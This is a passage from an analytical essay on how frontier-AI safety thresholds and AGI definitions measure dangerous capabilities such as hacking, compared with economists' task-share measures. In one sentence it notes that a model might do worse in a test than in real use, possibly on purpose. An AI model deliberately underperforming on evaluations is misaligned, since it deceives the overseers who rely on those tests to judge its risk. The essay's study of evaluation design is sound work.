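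- **High:** AI removes existing limits on the scale of cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.
- **Critical:** AI can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Alternatively, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

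A model reaches Critical if it meets either condition. A measure that uses the minimum score, by contrast, is high only if every score is high. That suits the claim that AI can do everything people do, but a model that can do one catastrophic thing is dangerous even if it can't do bookkeeping. For safety, the highest score among the dangerous abilities matters more than the lowest or average score.

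In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. That decision did not depend on the number of security analysts in the economy.

Some thresholds refer to jobs, but only those of a few specialists. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a model that helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Another of its thresholds covers AI that could substitute for one of the world's few leading experts in developing biological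 or chemical weapons. Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds of these experts. If 500 of them worked in the United States for $200,000 a year each, together they would earn about 0.001 percent of total US pay.

#### What the frameworks leave out

The frameworks cover the security group unevenly. None of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy is for hacking, although Anthropic tests its models for it. One threshold covers automated research in fields that could upset the global balance of power, including weapons development, but for now Anthropic plans to evaluate only AI research. OpenAI's tracked categories cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not intelligence analysis, criminal investigation or military command. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is at least close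 to what some intelligence services do.

OpenAI's criteria may explain part of this. Military planning might not meet the requirements to be measurable and new, because it is hard to measure and armies can already do great harm without AI. Secrecy is another obstacle, as OpenAI notes that responding to nuclear risks would involve handling classified information.

Separate reporting also takes more time and money than recalculating the measure. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that securing the environments where it trains and tests its models brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A model might also do worse in a test than in real use, deliberately or not. In its framework, OpenAI allows for this by assuming the model has the highest level of ability it could plausibly have.

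The companies mostly judge their own models, too. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's rules, criticizes their reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. The thresholds also change. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, one of which revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A model rated High under one version might not be under the next, so anyone comparing ratings over time needs to know which version applied.

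### Defining AGI by abilities or levels

Some definitions of AGI don't refer to jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, drawn from a long-established theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10 percent of an overall score.

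Because this measure scores abilities instead of jobs, it doesn't depend on who appears in the labor statistics. It also reports all ten scores, so readers can see a weak one. But the overall score hides weaknesses just as a task-share measure does. Each ability counts for 10 percent, so an AI could score 90 percent with nine perfect results and a zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that an AI unable to store any long-term memories could still earn nine points toward its overall score by scoring 90 percent on speed.

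The ten abilities don't include hacking, deceiving an opponent or commanding troops. Most well-educated adults can't do these things, so an AI could score 100 percent without being able to do them. Such an AI might be able to learn them, as people do, though that is more plausible for hacking than for work that people learn from secret files or in battle.

The choice of tests matters as well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge claims about AGI, points out that an established theory of human intelligence doesn't determine how to adapt the tests for AI or weight the results. It calls on researchers to disclose those choices.

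Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" from 2023 compares AI with skilled adults instead. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes its "Competent" AGI as performing at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, its "Expert" AGI at the 90th and its "Virtuoso" AGI at the 99th. If "skilled" means skilled at the task, AI has to compete with hackers at hacking, which is much harder than competing with educated adults in general.

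But the word "most" creates the same problem as in OpenAI's charter. An AI could qualify as an Expert AGI while hacking worse than the average professional, as long as hacking was one of the exceptions. The table of levels, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, also limits general AI to "non-physical tasks", which excludes most infantry work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the scheme for treating AI as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of breadth. More degrees would show how broad an AI's abilities are, but a reader would still need a list of those abilities to find out whether they include hacking.

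Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has since introduced a framework based on cognitive abilities. It argues that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Broader tests still wouldn't show whether an AI can get into a defended network unless somebody also tested that.

### The case for leaving the measure alone

Economists could reasonably refuse to change their task-share measures. They built them to estimate how AI will affect jobs, pay and output, and pay weights and an ordinary average suit that purpose. On this view, the mistake is treating an economic statistic as a safety indicator.

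This is a good argument for keeping the weights and the average. Changing them would break comparisons with earlier readings and make the measure worse at measuring task share, without making it a good test of danger. The companies' cyber thresholds are a better test of danger, even with their gaps.

This argument is a weaker reason not to report coverage. Economists also need to know which scores are estimates, and a measure of the whole economy that leaves out about 1 percent of pay because the workers who earn it are in the military is slightly inaccurate even for economic purposes.

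If the builders call the result a measure of AGI, they are partly to blame when readers assume it covers military and intelligence work, since many people would expect AGI to be able to fight and spy. A title such as "share of US civilian pay for work that AI can do" would take no extra work and would mislead readers much less often.
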